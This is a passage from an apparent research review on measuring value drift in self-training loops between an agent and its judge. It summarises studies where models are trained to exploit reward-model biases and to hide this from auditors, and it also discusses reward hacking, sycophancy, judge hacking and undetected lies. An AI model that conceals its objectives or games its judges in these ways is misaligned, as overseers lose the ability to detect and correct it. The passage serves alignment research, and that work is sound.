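The drift was therefore 45% larger than expected from the first round, although it looked smaller than expected when calculated in percentage points. The odds rule suits the kind of training Shapira and colleagues describe. For a judge that keeps two answers in six, the researcher should calculate the expected path using the rule of spread times agreement. In either case, the researcher should subtract the drift in the run with no planted bias from both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio.

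The ratio depends heavily on the first round, because any error in that round is multiplied by five. If each rate in the example came from 2,000 test answers, the true amplification could plausibly be between about 1.1 and 2.1. With 200 answers, the first-round rise would be barely distinguishable from chance, and the ratio would mean very little. Repeating the first round with many seeds would improve the estimate more than repeating the whole loop, and would take much less compute.

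### A bias that grew and a bias that shrank

A bias can grow every round and still have an amplification below 1. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop with no judge, in which a model trains on its own answers. The bias comes from the mix of prompts. The researchers favoured one group of prompts and reduced the other group's share each round, to imitate users leaving a service that works badly for them.

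In one task, the model continued news articles, and right-leaning articles were the favoured group. A classifier labelled the model's continuations of 1,000 articles from a balanced test set. For Llama 3.1 8B, the right-leaning share rose from 56% to 63%, then 68%, then 71% over three rounds. When the researchers replaced the model's text with real articles, the share reached only 60%.

Wang and colleagues call this amplification, meaning that the bias increased. The first round moved the log odds by 0.31, and all three rounds together moved them by 0.68. Three rounds like the first would have moved them by 0.92. This gives an amplification ratio of 0.73, or 0.69 after subtracting the drift with real articles. The first round is probably too uncertain to rule out a true ratio of 1, but these numbers are no evidence that the loop accelerates.

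A different bias, in mathematics, shrank over the rounds. It favoured easy problems, and the researchers measured it as the gap in accuracy between easy and hard ones. Overall accuracy also fell, so the gap narrowed partly because the model got worse. Anyone who looked only at the gap would have seen an improvement, so a researcher who plants a bias between two groups needs to report the result for each group as well as the difference.

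### Planting errors of known size and direction

The most careful control over a planted bias comes from work on mathematical reasoning. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan et al., 2025) examines models that reward themselves without a human-written answer key. In a common version of this method, the model answers the same question many times, and the most frequent answer counts as correct. If the model makes the same mistake most of the time, training rewards the mistake and makes it more frequent.

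The paper introduces three measures of reward error. To test them separately, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic, using correct rewards to which they added errors of a chosen size and kind.

| Measure | Definition | Effect in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward noise | Average distance between the reward given and the correct reward | More noise slowed learning, and enough of it made training collapse |
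| Self-feedback bias | 1 minus the average distance between the reward given and the reward the model would give itself | Strengthened right updates when the model's usual answer was right, and wrong ones when it was wrong |
| Symmetry bias | Reward withheld from right answers divided by excess reward for wrong ones, minus the ratio that random errors would produce | Excess reward did more harm than withheld reward at the same level of noise |

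For example, if half of the answers are right, random errors would affect right and wrong answers equally, and the expected ratio would be 1. If the actual ratio is 0.4, the symmetry bias is −0.6, so the judge is too generous.

An overly generous judge does more harm than an overly strict one because rewarding a wrong answer pushes the agent in a wrong direction, while withholding a reward from a right answer only weakens the push in the right direction. A researcher should therefore run both a bias and its reverse, rather than assume their effects will be equal and opposite.

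Tan and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, using an answer key to correct some of the rewards in a loop that rewarded its most common answers. Correcting 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the rewards given to wrong answers led to final accuracies of 57.6%, 66.6%, 75.4%, 83.1% and 96.0%. Correcting all of the wrongly withheld rewards led to 74.8%. Accuracy rose steadily as more of the rewards for wrong answers were corrected, but the results don't compare equal amounts of the two errors, because the loop may have made many more errors of one kind. The experiment that held noise constant is better evidence that rewarding wrong answers is worse than withholding rewards from right ones.

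Errors that depended on the agent's own answers also did substantially more harm than independent errors of the same size. A frozen judge with a fixed bonus keeps the same bias whatever the agent does, but if the judge is a copy of the agent and trains along with it, a planted bias may grow in the judge as it grows in the agent. Planting the same bias in both kinds of judge would show how much of any amplification comes from that feedback. The experiments that compared the two types of error used right and wrong sums, though, and nobody has shown that values respond the same way.

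### Spread and detection

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to the documents, for instance, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate and penalise health advice that tells people to see a doctor. They then used DPO, with a reward equal to the number of these biases an answer exploited. They left five biases out of this stage by removing every example in which one of them seemed relevant.

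After DPO, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often. It had apparently learned to exploit any bias that reward models were said to have, not only the ones it was rewarded for exploiting. Measuring only the rewarded behaviours can therefore miss other changes. But the documents had told the model about all of the biases, so the result doesn't show that a planted preference for chocolate would spread to something unrelated.

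The training method made a large difference. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to copy the high-reward answers instead, it exploited the trained biases more than before but the held-out ones less. They suggest that their filter missed some answers that could have used a held-out bias but didn't, and that the model learned from these not to use the held-out biases. Whatever the explanation, a bias may spread further under DPO than in a loop that copies selected answers.

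Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the model not to admit what it was doing. Before this training, an automated interrogator could often get the model to mention the biases. Afterwards, the model almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew what to ask about, but it still exploited the biases as often as before. A researcher who thought to test for a particular bias could therefore still find it by counting the model's choices, but not by asking the model about its aims.

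Examining the model's internals with a sparse autoencoder gave a partial lead. One feature was active when the model exploited several different biases, such as those toward needless decimal places and film recommendations. But the feature also responded to ordinary technical text, and the researchers weren't sure it would have helped a team that didn't already know the answer.

Planting a bias makes detection measurable because the experimenter knows the right answer. One person can plant biases of several strengths and give the saved agents, along with some that have no planted bias, to colleagues or an automated method without saying which is which. The detection limit is the weakest bias they reliably find, and the false alarm rate is how often they report a bias in agents that have none planted. Anthropic's *AuditBench* is a larger test of this kind, with 56 models that each have one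 of 14 hidden behaviours. Automated investigators sometimes had the relevant evidence but failed to form a correct hypothesis from it.

Reading the training answers may not be enough either. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's choices can pass on a preference even when the answers have no apparent connection to it.

### Planting the trait in the agent

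Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, started with agents that already had a fault. Consistency training teaches a model to answer similarly across different samples or versions of a prompt, mostly by using its own outputs in place of human labels. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to show one of four faults, which gave them 108 model organisms, and then applied seven methods of consistency training. Five of the methods have the model produce its own training answers, as in an agent–judge loop:

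| Planted fault | Share of runs in which training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Training for consistency usually removed reward hacking but strengthened sycophancy. Africa and Mani think this is because such training favours behaviour that is already consistent. Their sycophantic models agreed with users in much the same way each time, while their reward-hacking models used many different tricks.

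As a control, the researchers had the models write one answer per prompt and train on it, with no scoring or selection. This alone reduced reward hacking by 7.1 percentage points, while sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points. Much of the reduction in reward hacking in these results may therefore come from training a model on its own text. A researcher who plants a trait in the agent needs this control because the trait may fade for reasons unrelated to the judge.

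The increase in sycophancy is harder to explain. Sycophancy rose by 7.8 points when the model revised its own draft, and by 4.2 points when the method kept the answer the model was most confident in. Africa and Mani attribute the increase to scoring and selection. However, in most of their tests, high-scoring answers were hardly more or less likely to show the fault than low-scoring ones, and revising a draft involves no choice between candidates. Selection probably contributed, but the evidence doesn't establish that it was the main cause. Sycophancy also rose, and reward hacking also fell, with an outside reward model, so the result isn't limited to models that grade themselves.

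The change in sycophancy also depended on the starting model, with an average rise of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama and a fall of 0.2 points in versions already trained to follow instructions. A fault that researchers induce by fine-tuning may also respond differently from one that develops by itself, and Africa and Mani acknowledge that they can't tell how well their models represent natural cases.

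### Which planted biases resemble real ones

A judge with a bonus for gambling is convenient, but real judges are more likely to have other biases. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which tests for 12 biases. Seven concern the style of an answer: its length, formatting, confident tone, emotional tone, appeals to authority, flattery of the user, and specific details such as numbers. Two concern the surrounding text, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. The other three concern the order of the answers and statements about gender or race.

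The benchmark separates error, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36, from bias, which is changing a verdict when only an irrelevant feature changes. For most of the style biases, the researchers rewrote pairs of answers so that only the worse answer had the feature. They then counted how many of a judge's originally correct choices became wrong.

| Judge | Correct choices that became wrong | Net fall in accuracy |
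|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 2.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.2% | 10.3 points |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 42.4% | 20.0 points |

The last column, calculated from the benchmark's counts, also includes wrong choices that became correct. Claude made 384 changes for the worse and 291 for the better, so much of its apparent bias may be inconsistency. These judges are no longer among the strongest models, but small loops often use models of about the size of Qwen3-8B. A researcher could match this range by planting bonuses that lower a judge's accuracy by about 2, 10 and 20 points.

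A preference for length is a better bias to plant than a preference for answer order, because an agent can easily write more but can't control the order of the answers. Both biases were common in Qwen3-8B. It changed 45.8% of its correct choices when the order of the answers changed, and a preference for length affected 41.2% of its correct choices. As long as the researcher shuffles the answers, however, the order bias adds noise and gives the agent nothing to learn.

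None of the 12 biases is a preference for risk. The closest to the coin-toss judge's preference for neat calculations is the preference for specific details, which affected 12.5% of Qwen3-8B's correct choices. Planting this bias would be more realistic than rewarding gambles directly. The researcher would know how much more often the agent should include calculations, and could measure whether gambling increases with them.

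The list is also incomplete. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and found that a leading open reward model often preferred answers with redundant spacing or invented content. Running such a search on the chosen judge before planting a bias would show which biases it already has, including any that might strengthen or cancel the planted one.

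## Running the loop for many rounds

A researcher who plants a bias in the judge knows how strongly it influences the agent in one round, but not where that influence leads over many rounds. Most published loops stop too early to show this. Yuan and colleagues put their model through the judged loop only twice. Stroganov's run produced 101 versions, but it rewrote a prompt and didn't change the model's weights.

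After many rounds, a value may have settled or still be moving steadily. It may have wandered at random, or risen and then fallen. The agent may also have collapsed, giving nearly identical or useless answers. These outcomes can be hard to tell apart in the first two or three rounds.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, gives a clear example. Zhang trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking for five rounds on its own solutions to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and varied the rule for which solutions to keep. These are the accuracies on the test set:

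| Solutions kept | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, at random | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| All with the right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Right answer, and working that passes automatic checks | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

After one round, all three loops had improved, and the strictest rule was slightly behind the answer-only rule. By round five, the strictest rule was 5.2 points ahead, while the unfiltered loop had fallen 7.3 points below its starting level. Repeated evaluations varied by one or two points, so the differences between the two filters in the first two rounds mean very little.

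A reversal can take much longer to appear, and stopping when accuracy levels off can make a flawed judge look reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems. The agent acted as its own judge, and the reward was the log of the probability that it would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a run trained on the true answers. When training continued well past this plateau, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

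Averaging the scores of four judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answer in 10% of its prompts prevented it, and even with 1%, there was only a slight decline. Answers shown to the judge can't also be used for the audit.

Reversal isn't inevitable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the agent's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. But 100 steps may be too few to reveal a failure that begins long after accuracy stops rising.

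### Seeds and rounds

The simplest model of drift gives each round a steady push, μ, plus an independent random step with standard deviation σ. After t rounds the steady part has moved the value by μt. The variances of the random steps add up, so their combined standard deviation is σ√t. Averaging over n seeds divides that by √n, and the ratio of drift to standard error is

μt / (σ√(t/n)) = (μ/σ) × √(n × t)

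With a drift of 0.01 and noise of 0.05 per round, the ratio of the expected shift to its standard error is 0.2 × √(n × t), where n is the number of seeds and t is the number of rounds. The ratio reaches two when n × t = 100. For example, ten seeds run for ten rounds each would give an expected shift of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05.

That is a minimum, because if the expected result is exactly two standard errors, about half of all experiments will fall below that threshold by chance. For the usual 80% power, the expected result has to be 2.8 standard errors, which takes 196 seed-rounds.

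Errors in measuring the value don't build up from round to round. If the 0.05 came entirely from the test, and the researcher compared only the first and last measurements, the error in the difference would be 0.07 no matter how long the run was. Two seeds of ten rounds would then be enough. The frozen-agent control shows how much of the noise comes from the test.

The √t rule also fails once a value has moved far enough. In Riis's model of a system that retrains on text without a judge, a form's share p takes a random step with variance p(1 − p)/M each generation, where M samples replace the old text. With p = 0.5 and M = 100, the step has a standard deviation of 0.05, as above. Steps shrink as p approaches 0 or 1, and a form that disappears never returns. Working through the recursion gives a standard deviation across runs of about 0.16 after 10 rounds, as the √t rule predicts, but 0.40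 after 100 rounds, where the rule predicts 0.50. The standard deviation can never exceed 0.50, a limit it approaches as all the runs end at one extreme or the other. So if half the agents in an experiment always gamble and half never do, a judge need not have caused it.

Replacing only part of the text each round helps a great deal because it shrinks the random step. If new samples replace a fifth of the text, the step is a fifth as large.

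The formula treats seeds and rounds as interchangeable, which is right only if every round resembles the one before. A hundred seeds of one round would measure the first push precisely but couldn't show whether the push fades, whether the value settles, or whether the agent finds a weakness in the judge at round 30. In *value dynamics*, most of the movement came in the first round, so multiplying that round by ten would have badly overestimated the movement over ten rounds.

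Running longer can't replace repeating the run with different seeds either. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes three runs of the same setup on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In one, the answers shrank from 82 tokens to five or fewer by step 15. Another collapsed in the same way but recovered after step 1,400, and the third never collapsed. In the run that collapsed first, 87% to 98% of the groups of answers ended up with identical rewards within the group, which left the agent almost nothing to learn from. A researcher who had only one of these runs would have drawn a different conclusion depending on which one it was, and three seeds are far too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

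### A loop small enough to measure exactly

Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, removed sampling error from the measurements by making the loop tiny. An output is a string of four symbols from a set of eight, so there are only 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Each output has a fixed true quality, which the judge doesn't see. The agent and the judge are small neural networks, and Sarr trained the judge beforehand so that its scores partly matched true quality.

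With so few outputs, a computer can go through them all, so Sarr could calculate the agent's average true quality exactly, as well as the variety of its outputs and the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

In the baseline, the judge trains on the agent's outputs while the agent trains on the judge's scores. Sarr ran it with five seeds. True quality rose in the first round and barely rose after that, but the judge's average score kept rising. By the third round, the agent was producing nearly the same output every time. One run got stuck on a much worse output than the others.

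Sarr then changed how the judge learned:

| Judge | Final true quality | Final correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, updated along with the agent | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Updated once per ten agent updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Slower updates plus periodic correction | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Periodically reset | 1.770 | 0.718 |
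| Anchored to true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

The periodic correction used true labels for a held-out 5% sample of outputs. The anchored judge had direct access to true quality during training, so Sarr treats it as an upper bound rather than a practical method. It does show that the agent could produce better outputs.

Sarr's main practical advice is to update the judge more slowly than the agent. The evidence is suggestive, but weaker than it looks in the table. Sarr reports the best of three update speeds and the best of six versions of the correction, so the correction's 0.065 advantage could easily come from picking the best result. The bad seed also lowers the baseline average. Averaging several judges removed that outlier but did not raise the best quality the runs could reach.

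It's also unclear why slow updates beat a frozen judge by 0.3. The ordinary updates contain no ground truth, so they give the judge no new information about quality. Perhaps a slowly changing judge keeps the agent searching for longer. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between a frozen Qwen3 judge and one that changed along with the agent, so the advice may not apply to language models. Supplying some true answers helped in both experiments, and I expect that result to last.

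### Retraining the judge on fresh labels

Developers who use human feedback often retrain the judge too, but with new outside information each time. They collect preferences on the latest agent's answers, train a new reward model on them, and optimise the agent again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four iterations of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The agent had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for the human raters. They ran nearly every setting with eight seeds, and one with four because of the compute required.

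The reward models became more reliable with each iteration, and the agent's true reward rose. For most methods, the gains shrank after about three iterations. Training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best.

Restarting the agent from the original fine-tuned model at each iteration was the most robust option. When the agent instead continued from its last version, it did not recover from over-optimising in the second iteration, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Blending the old and new weights helped on average but didn't rescue the worst seeds.

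Restarting makes sense for a developer, but it stops changes from building up in the agent's weights, which is much of what a drift experiment is meant to study. Changes can still pass from round to round through the data and the judge. Running the loop with and without restarts would show how much of the drift comes through the weights and how much through the data and the judge.

An older formula predicts how much retraining should help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that during reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model, the true reward follows

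R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current agent and the original. The coefficient α sets how fast true reward rises, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it as d grows.

Now divide the same distance into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. Each stage covers d/k and adds (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)). Adding up all k stages gives

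R = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

so retraining adds β × d × log k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, the true reward is 3.1 with one reward model, 5.2 with two, 7.3 with four and 9.3 with eight. Each doubling adds the same amount, so each additional stage adds less than the one before.

Gao and colleagues assume that the coefficients stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. The calculation also treats the new reward model's errors as starting from zero at each stage. They warn that the result can hold only up to some maximum k, because the original formula breaks down at very short distances. Without that limit, the result would imply that reward could grow forever through repeated retraining.

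Wolf and colleagues' results fit the general pattern of shrinking gains, but four iterations are too few to distinguish a slow logarithmic rise from a ceiling. The agent that failed to recover also contradicts the idea of a fresh start. The formula relies on new labels from outside the loop, so it gives no reason to expect the same benefit when a judge retrains on its own verdicts.

### What two theorems assume

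Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem to conflict. One proves that a self-rewarding loop overcomes a poor start, and the other proves that a loop can get worse at every step while its score improves.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent whose reward for an answer is the log of the probability it already gives that answer. The paper describes the starting model by κ₀, the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability the model gives its most likely answer. If p is 0.01 on every prompt, κ₀ is 100.

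Their theorem limits the share of prompts on which the final agent is still unsure, meaning that it gives its top answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here n is the number of training examples per round, and T is the number of rounds. The value c is the lowest probability that the agent gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log probability between its top answer and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that c and γ stay above zero and that the model can represent the ideal result of each update.

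Only the κ₀ term depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. But the definition of c includes the starting round, so κ₀ is at most 1/c, and the κ₀ term is never larger than the 1/√c beside it. Since the 1/√c term doesn't shrink with more rounds, running the loop longer can at most halve the limit.

A bigger problem for studying values is that the theorem concerns how sure the agent is, not whether its answers are right. Under this reward, an ideal update raises the odds between two answers to some power above 1. If that power is 1.5, an agent that gambles 60% of the time will gamble 96% of the time after five rounds, and one that starts at 40% will end at 4%. Both agents have become sure, in line with the theorem, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 92. This fits an earlier proof, described in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026),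 that repeated self-training amplifies a model's existing biases if the model learns roughly as a Bayesian would.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate that accepts an update only if it raises a score measured under a time limit. The true score has no time limit. They construct a series of programs in which every accepted update raises the measured score and lowers the true one.

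Suppose there are ten tasks. The first program solves all of them, but too slowly to count toward the measured score, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update speeds up the solution to one task and breaks the solution to another. After five updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5. With 2k tasks, both scores equal k after k updates.

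The construction works without deception and with a gate that applies its rule perfectly, but it requires the true score to depend on something the gate can't observe. The proof shows that such a series exists, not that training is likely to find one. The judge–truth gap closes completely as the program gets worse, so researchers auditing a program should report its accuracy as well as the gap.

The two theorems are compatible. An agent can become surer of its answers in every round while its true score falls.

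### Changing the judge at fixed points

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between freezing the judge and letting it change constantly. The system searches for better agents by repeatedly editing the code around a language model, without changing the model's weights. It divides the search into periods and keeps the judge frozen within each one.

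Meanwhile, the search also produces rival judges and tests them on trusted examples, such as proofs with human grades. At the end of a period, a rival replaces the current judge only if it does better on those examples. Judges are compared by a cautious estimate, the 5th percentile of their plausible success rates, so that a judge doesn't win because of a few lucky verdicts. A judge with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 scores about 0.64, which is lower than the score of about 0.73 for a judge with 80 out of 100.

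After replacing a judge, the system deletes every score that depended on it and rescores old agents only when the search returns to them. The periods end at checkpoints set at powers of two, such as 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 evaluations, and the main runs had a budget of 12,288. If each checkpoint comes after ρ times as many evaluations as the one before, and B is the total budget, the reprocessing takes at most ρB/(ρ − 1) evaluations. For powers of two, that is 2B, or 24,576. Rescoring everything after every evaluation would take about 75 million.

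The reported gains are promising but uncertain. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed judge, a difference of two tasks out of 28. On Polyglot, another coding test, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166. The main comparisons used only one search per method, so they don't measure how much the results vary by chance. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, from the University of Cambridge, describes the work as preliminary and in need of longer searches.

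A result about the judges is more relevant to drift. The fixed-judge search produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues rewarded later reviewers for rejecting the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. The reviewer they selected accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time.

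Those experiments didn't measure values, and a judge can score better on trusted examples while favoring gambles more. An experimenter who borrows this design should test how well each new judge agrees with the value being studied before using it. Having the old and new judges score the same saved answers would also show how much of any later jump comes from replacing the judge.

### Cost and when to measure

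Runs with different seeds can happen at the same time, but each round within a run has to wait for the one before. If a round takes an hour, ten seeds of ten rounds take ten hours on ten machines, while one run of 100 rounds takes 100 hours however many machines are available. The computing needn't be expensive. Zhang generated about 60,000 solutions per round on four graphics processors with 24 GB of memory each. Ten seeds of ten rounds would be 20 times as many rounds as one of Zhang's five-round conditions.

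Human ratings can cost far more. At the earlier figures of 1,600 ratings per version and $1.25 per rating, auditing one version costs $2,000. Auditing a 64-round run at the start and after every round would cost $130,000 per seed, while auditing it only at rounds 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 would cost $16,000. This schedule measures most often in the early rounds, when values tend to move fastest, and still covers the late rounds, when reversals appear.

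| What to measure | When |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, answer length, spread within each prompt's answers | Every round |
| The fixed value questions and any checkable answers | Every round |
| Human ratings | Rounds 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 |
| A slower, more thorough check of what the judge can't see | Round 0, midway and the last round |

Simple measures such as answer length can catch failures that the judge's score misses. In one run in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, an agent tested on writing database queries drifted into a format that the grading program rejected. None of its first 400 answers used that format, but 391 of the last 400 did. The judge's reward didn't rise, so it didn't reveal the problem, but the average answer grew from about 30 tokens to 67.

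Experimenters should compare every measurement with the starting agent's as well as the previous round's. Sahoo and colleagues do this because noise between neighbouring rounds can hide a slow trend. A drift of 0.01 per round is hard to detect against noise of 0.05, but it adds up to 0.20 after 20 rounds.

Saving every version of the agent lets the researcher audit skipped rounds later. If the audit finds nothing wrong at round 32 but a clear failure at round 64, the researcher can audit round 48 and keep halving the interval, finding the round where the failure began in five audits. This works only if the failure persists. If an agent collapses and recovers between two audits, only the quicker measures could catch it.

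The researcher should also choose the run length and the main comparison before starting. If a value changes only at random, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises that chance to about 19%.

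## Varying the size of the agent and the judge

Even a long run with many seeds measures drift for only one pair of models. The systems people worry about are much larger than any a researcher can afford to train in a loop, so the researcher needs to measure how drift changes with model size and extrapolate to sizes nobody has tested.

Agent size, judge size, the ability gap between the two, and the agent's accuracy on the task usually change together. A larger agent tends to get more answers right, and if the judge is a copy of the agent, the judge grows too. Unless researchers know which of these factors causes the drift, they can't predict what will happen when a developer changes only one.

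### A grid of sizes

Suppose a loop raises an agent's gambling rate by the following numbers of percentage points. The figures are invented, and 1B means one billion parameters.

| | 1B judge | 4B judge | 16B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B agent | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 4B agent | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| 16B agent | 32 | 28 | 24 |

Making the agent four times larger adds 6 points, and making the judge four times larger removes 4. A researcher who grows both together runs only the cells on the diagonal and sees 20, 22 and 24. The scores would be the same if making the agent four times larger added 2 points and judge size had no effect. Both explanations predict 26 points for a 64B agent with a 64B judge. But for a 64B agent with a 4B judge, the first predicts 34 and the second predicts 26. A diagonal sweep therefore supports forecasts only for larger pairs with the same ratio of agent size to judge size.

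The full grid separates the effect of agent size from that of judge size, but it still can't isolate the effect of the ability gap. If ability rises by the same amount with each doubling of size, the gap is the agent's ability minus the judge's. "Plus 6 for the agent, minus 4 for the judge" is then equivalent to "plus 2 for the agent, plus 4 for the gap", and no amount of data can distinguish them.

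The gap shows up as a separate cause only if its effect is uneven, for example if drift jumps once the agent is more capable than the judge. To check for this, the researcher can take four cells that form a square in the table, add each pair of opposite corners, and compare the two sums. In the top left, 20 + 22 and 16 + 26 both equal 42, so these cells show no sign of an uneven effect. If drift rose by another 10 points when the agent overtook the judge, the 26 would be 36 and the sums would be 42 and 52.

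Parameter counts are also a poor guide to ability across model families. *HARVE* (2026) tested whether eight reward models preferred good answers to answers that exploit a reward model's weaknesses. A 20B model did worse in most categories than 3B and 8B models from another family. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, agents fooled the larger judge in each family less deeply. But among judges of 7B to 8B, the paper's measure of how deeply they were fooled levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. That range of 0.48 is slightly wider than the biggest improvement from size within a family, 0.44. It is safer to build each grid from one family and repeat it in another than to mix families in one trend.

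Researchers need to control for accuracy separately from size, since Zhou found that accuracy predicted the judge–truth gap better than size did. Zhou's restrictive answer format lowered an agent's accuracy without changing its size, and harder problems would do the same. If every agent in the grid works on both an easy and a hard set of tasks, the researcher can compare agents of different sizes at similar accuracy. In an experiment on values, those tasks can be the audit's checkable questions about bets.

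### The 2022 scaling laws

Sweeps usually follow the 2022 scaling-law study by Gao and colleagues. They used a 6B gold model to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimised a 1.2B agent against each one.

For reinforcement learning, gold reward followed the formula given earlier, d × (α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original agent. They also tested best-of-n, in which the agent writes n answers and the reward model picks one, with no training. The formula there is

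R = d × (α − βd)

Again α sets the early rise and β the later fall, but the two methods have different coefficients. With the invented values used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.3, the whole reinforcement-learning curve looks like this:

| Distance d | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward R | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = e^(α/β − 1) = 10.3 and has height β × d = 3.1. Optimising past this point makes the agent worse, and by d = 28 it has lost everything it gained.

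The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same at every size, while β fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Forecasting the peak for a larger judge therefore only requires predicting β, but the peak is sensitive to β. Suppose β is 0.30 for a reward model of 30 million parameters and 0.27 for one of 300 million, so the trend predicts 0.24 for one of 3 billion. The peaks would be 3.1, 4.0 and 5.7. If β for the largest model were actually 0.25, its peak would be only 5.0, so a 4% error in β would produce a 12% error in the peak.

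Gao and colleagues also made a prediction in advance. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. This test extended the amount of optimisation but not the size of the models. They tried only two agent sizes, 1.2B and 6B. The larger agent gained less, but to their surprise both peaked at almost the same divergence. They also left out two reward models below 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance and didn't fit the trend, so the smooth law holds only above a certain reward model size.

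For an experiment on values, a researcher could plot the gambling rate against d at each size and see whether the shape of the curve changes smoothly. The formulas may not carry over, because gambling may not rise and then fall. They also assume a fixed reward model, without the log k term that retraining adds. Even if they don't carry over, the researcher should compare sizes at the same distance from the starting agent, since the same number of updates can move a small model and a large one by different amounts. The training method also has to stay the same, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result.

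### A lie detector from 1B to 405B

The largest recent sweep of model sizes comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models from 1B to 405B parameters and Qwen models from 0.6B to 32B. They tested a way of labelling training data when most of the labels come from cheap labellers that are easily fooled.

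A lie detector, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, checks a truthful and a deceptive answer to each prompt. Answers it flags go to a simulated expert who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a simulated cheap labeller who prefers undetected lies. Under the scores the researchers chose, a lie that escapes the detector beats the truth about 73% of the time, while a flagged lie does so about 12% of the time. A reward model learns from these choices, and the agent then trains against the reward model.

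When the detector caught 99% of lies in the labelling stage, undetected lies fell from 34% of the trained agent's answers at 1B to 14% at 405B. The researchers adjusted the training penalty to keep the KL divergence near 0.15 at every size, so the smaller models weren't more deceptive merely because training had moved them further. The trend was robust only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. Below that, it depended on a single run at 405B. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier pattern.

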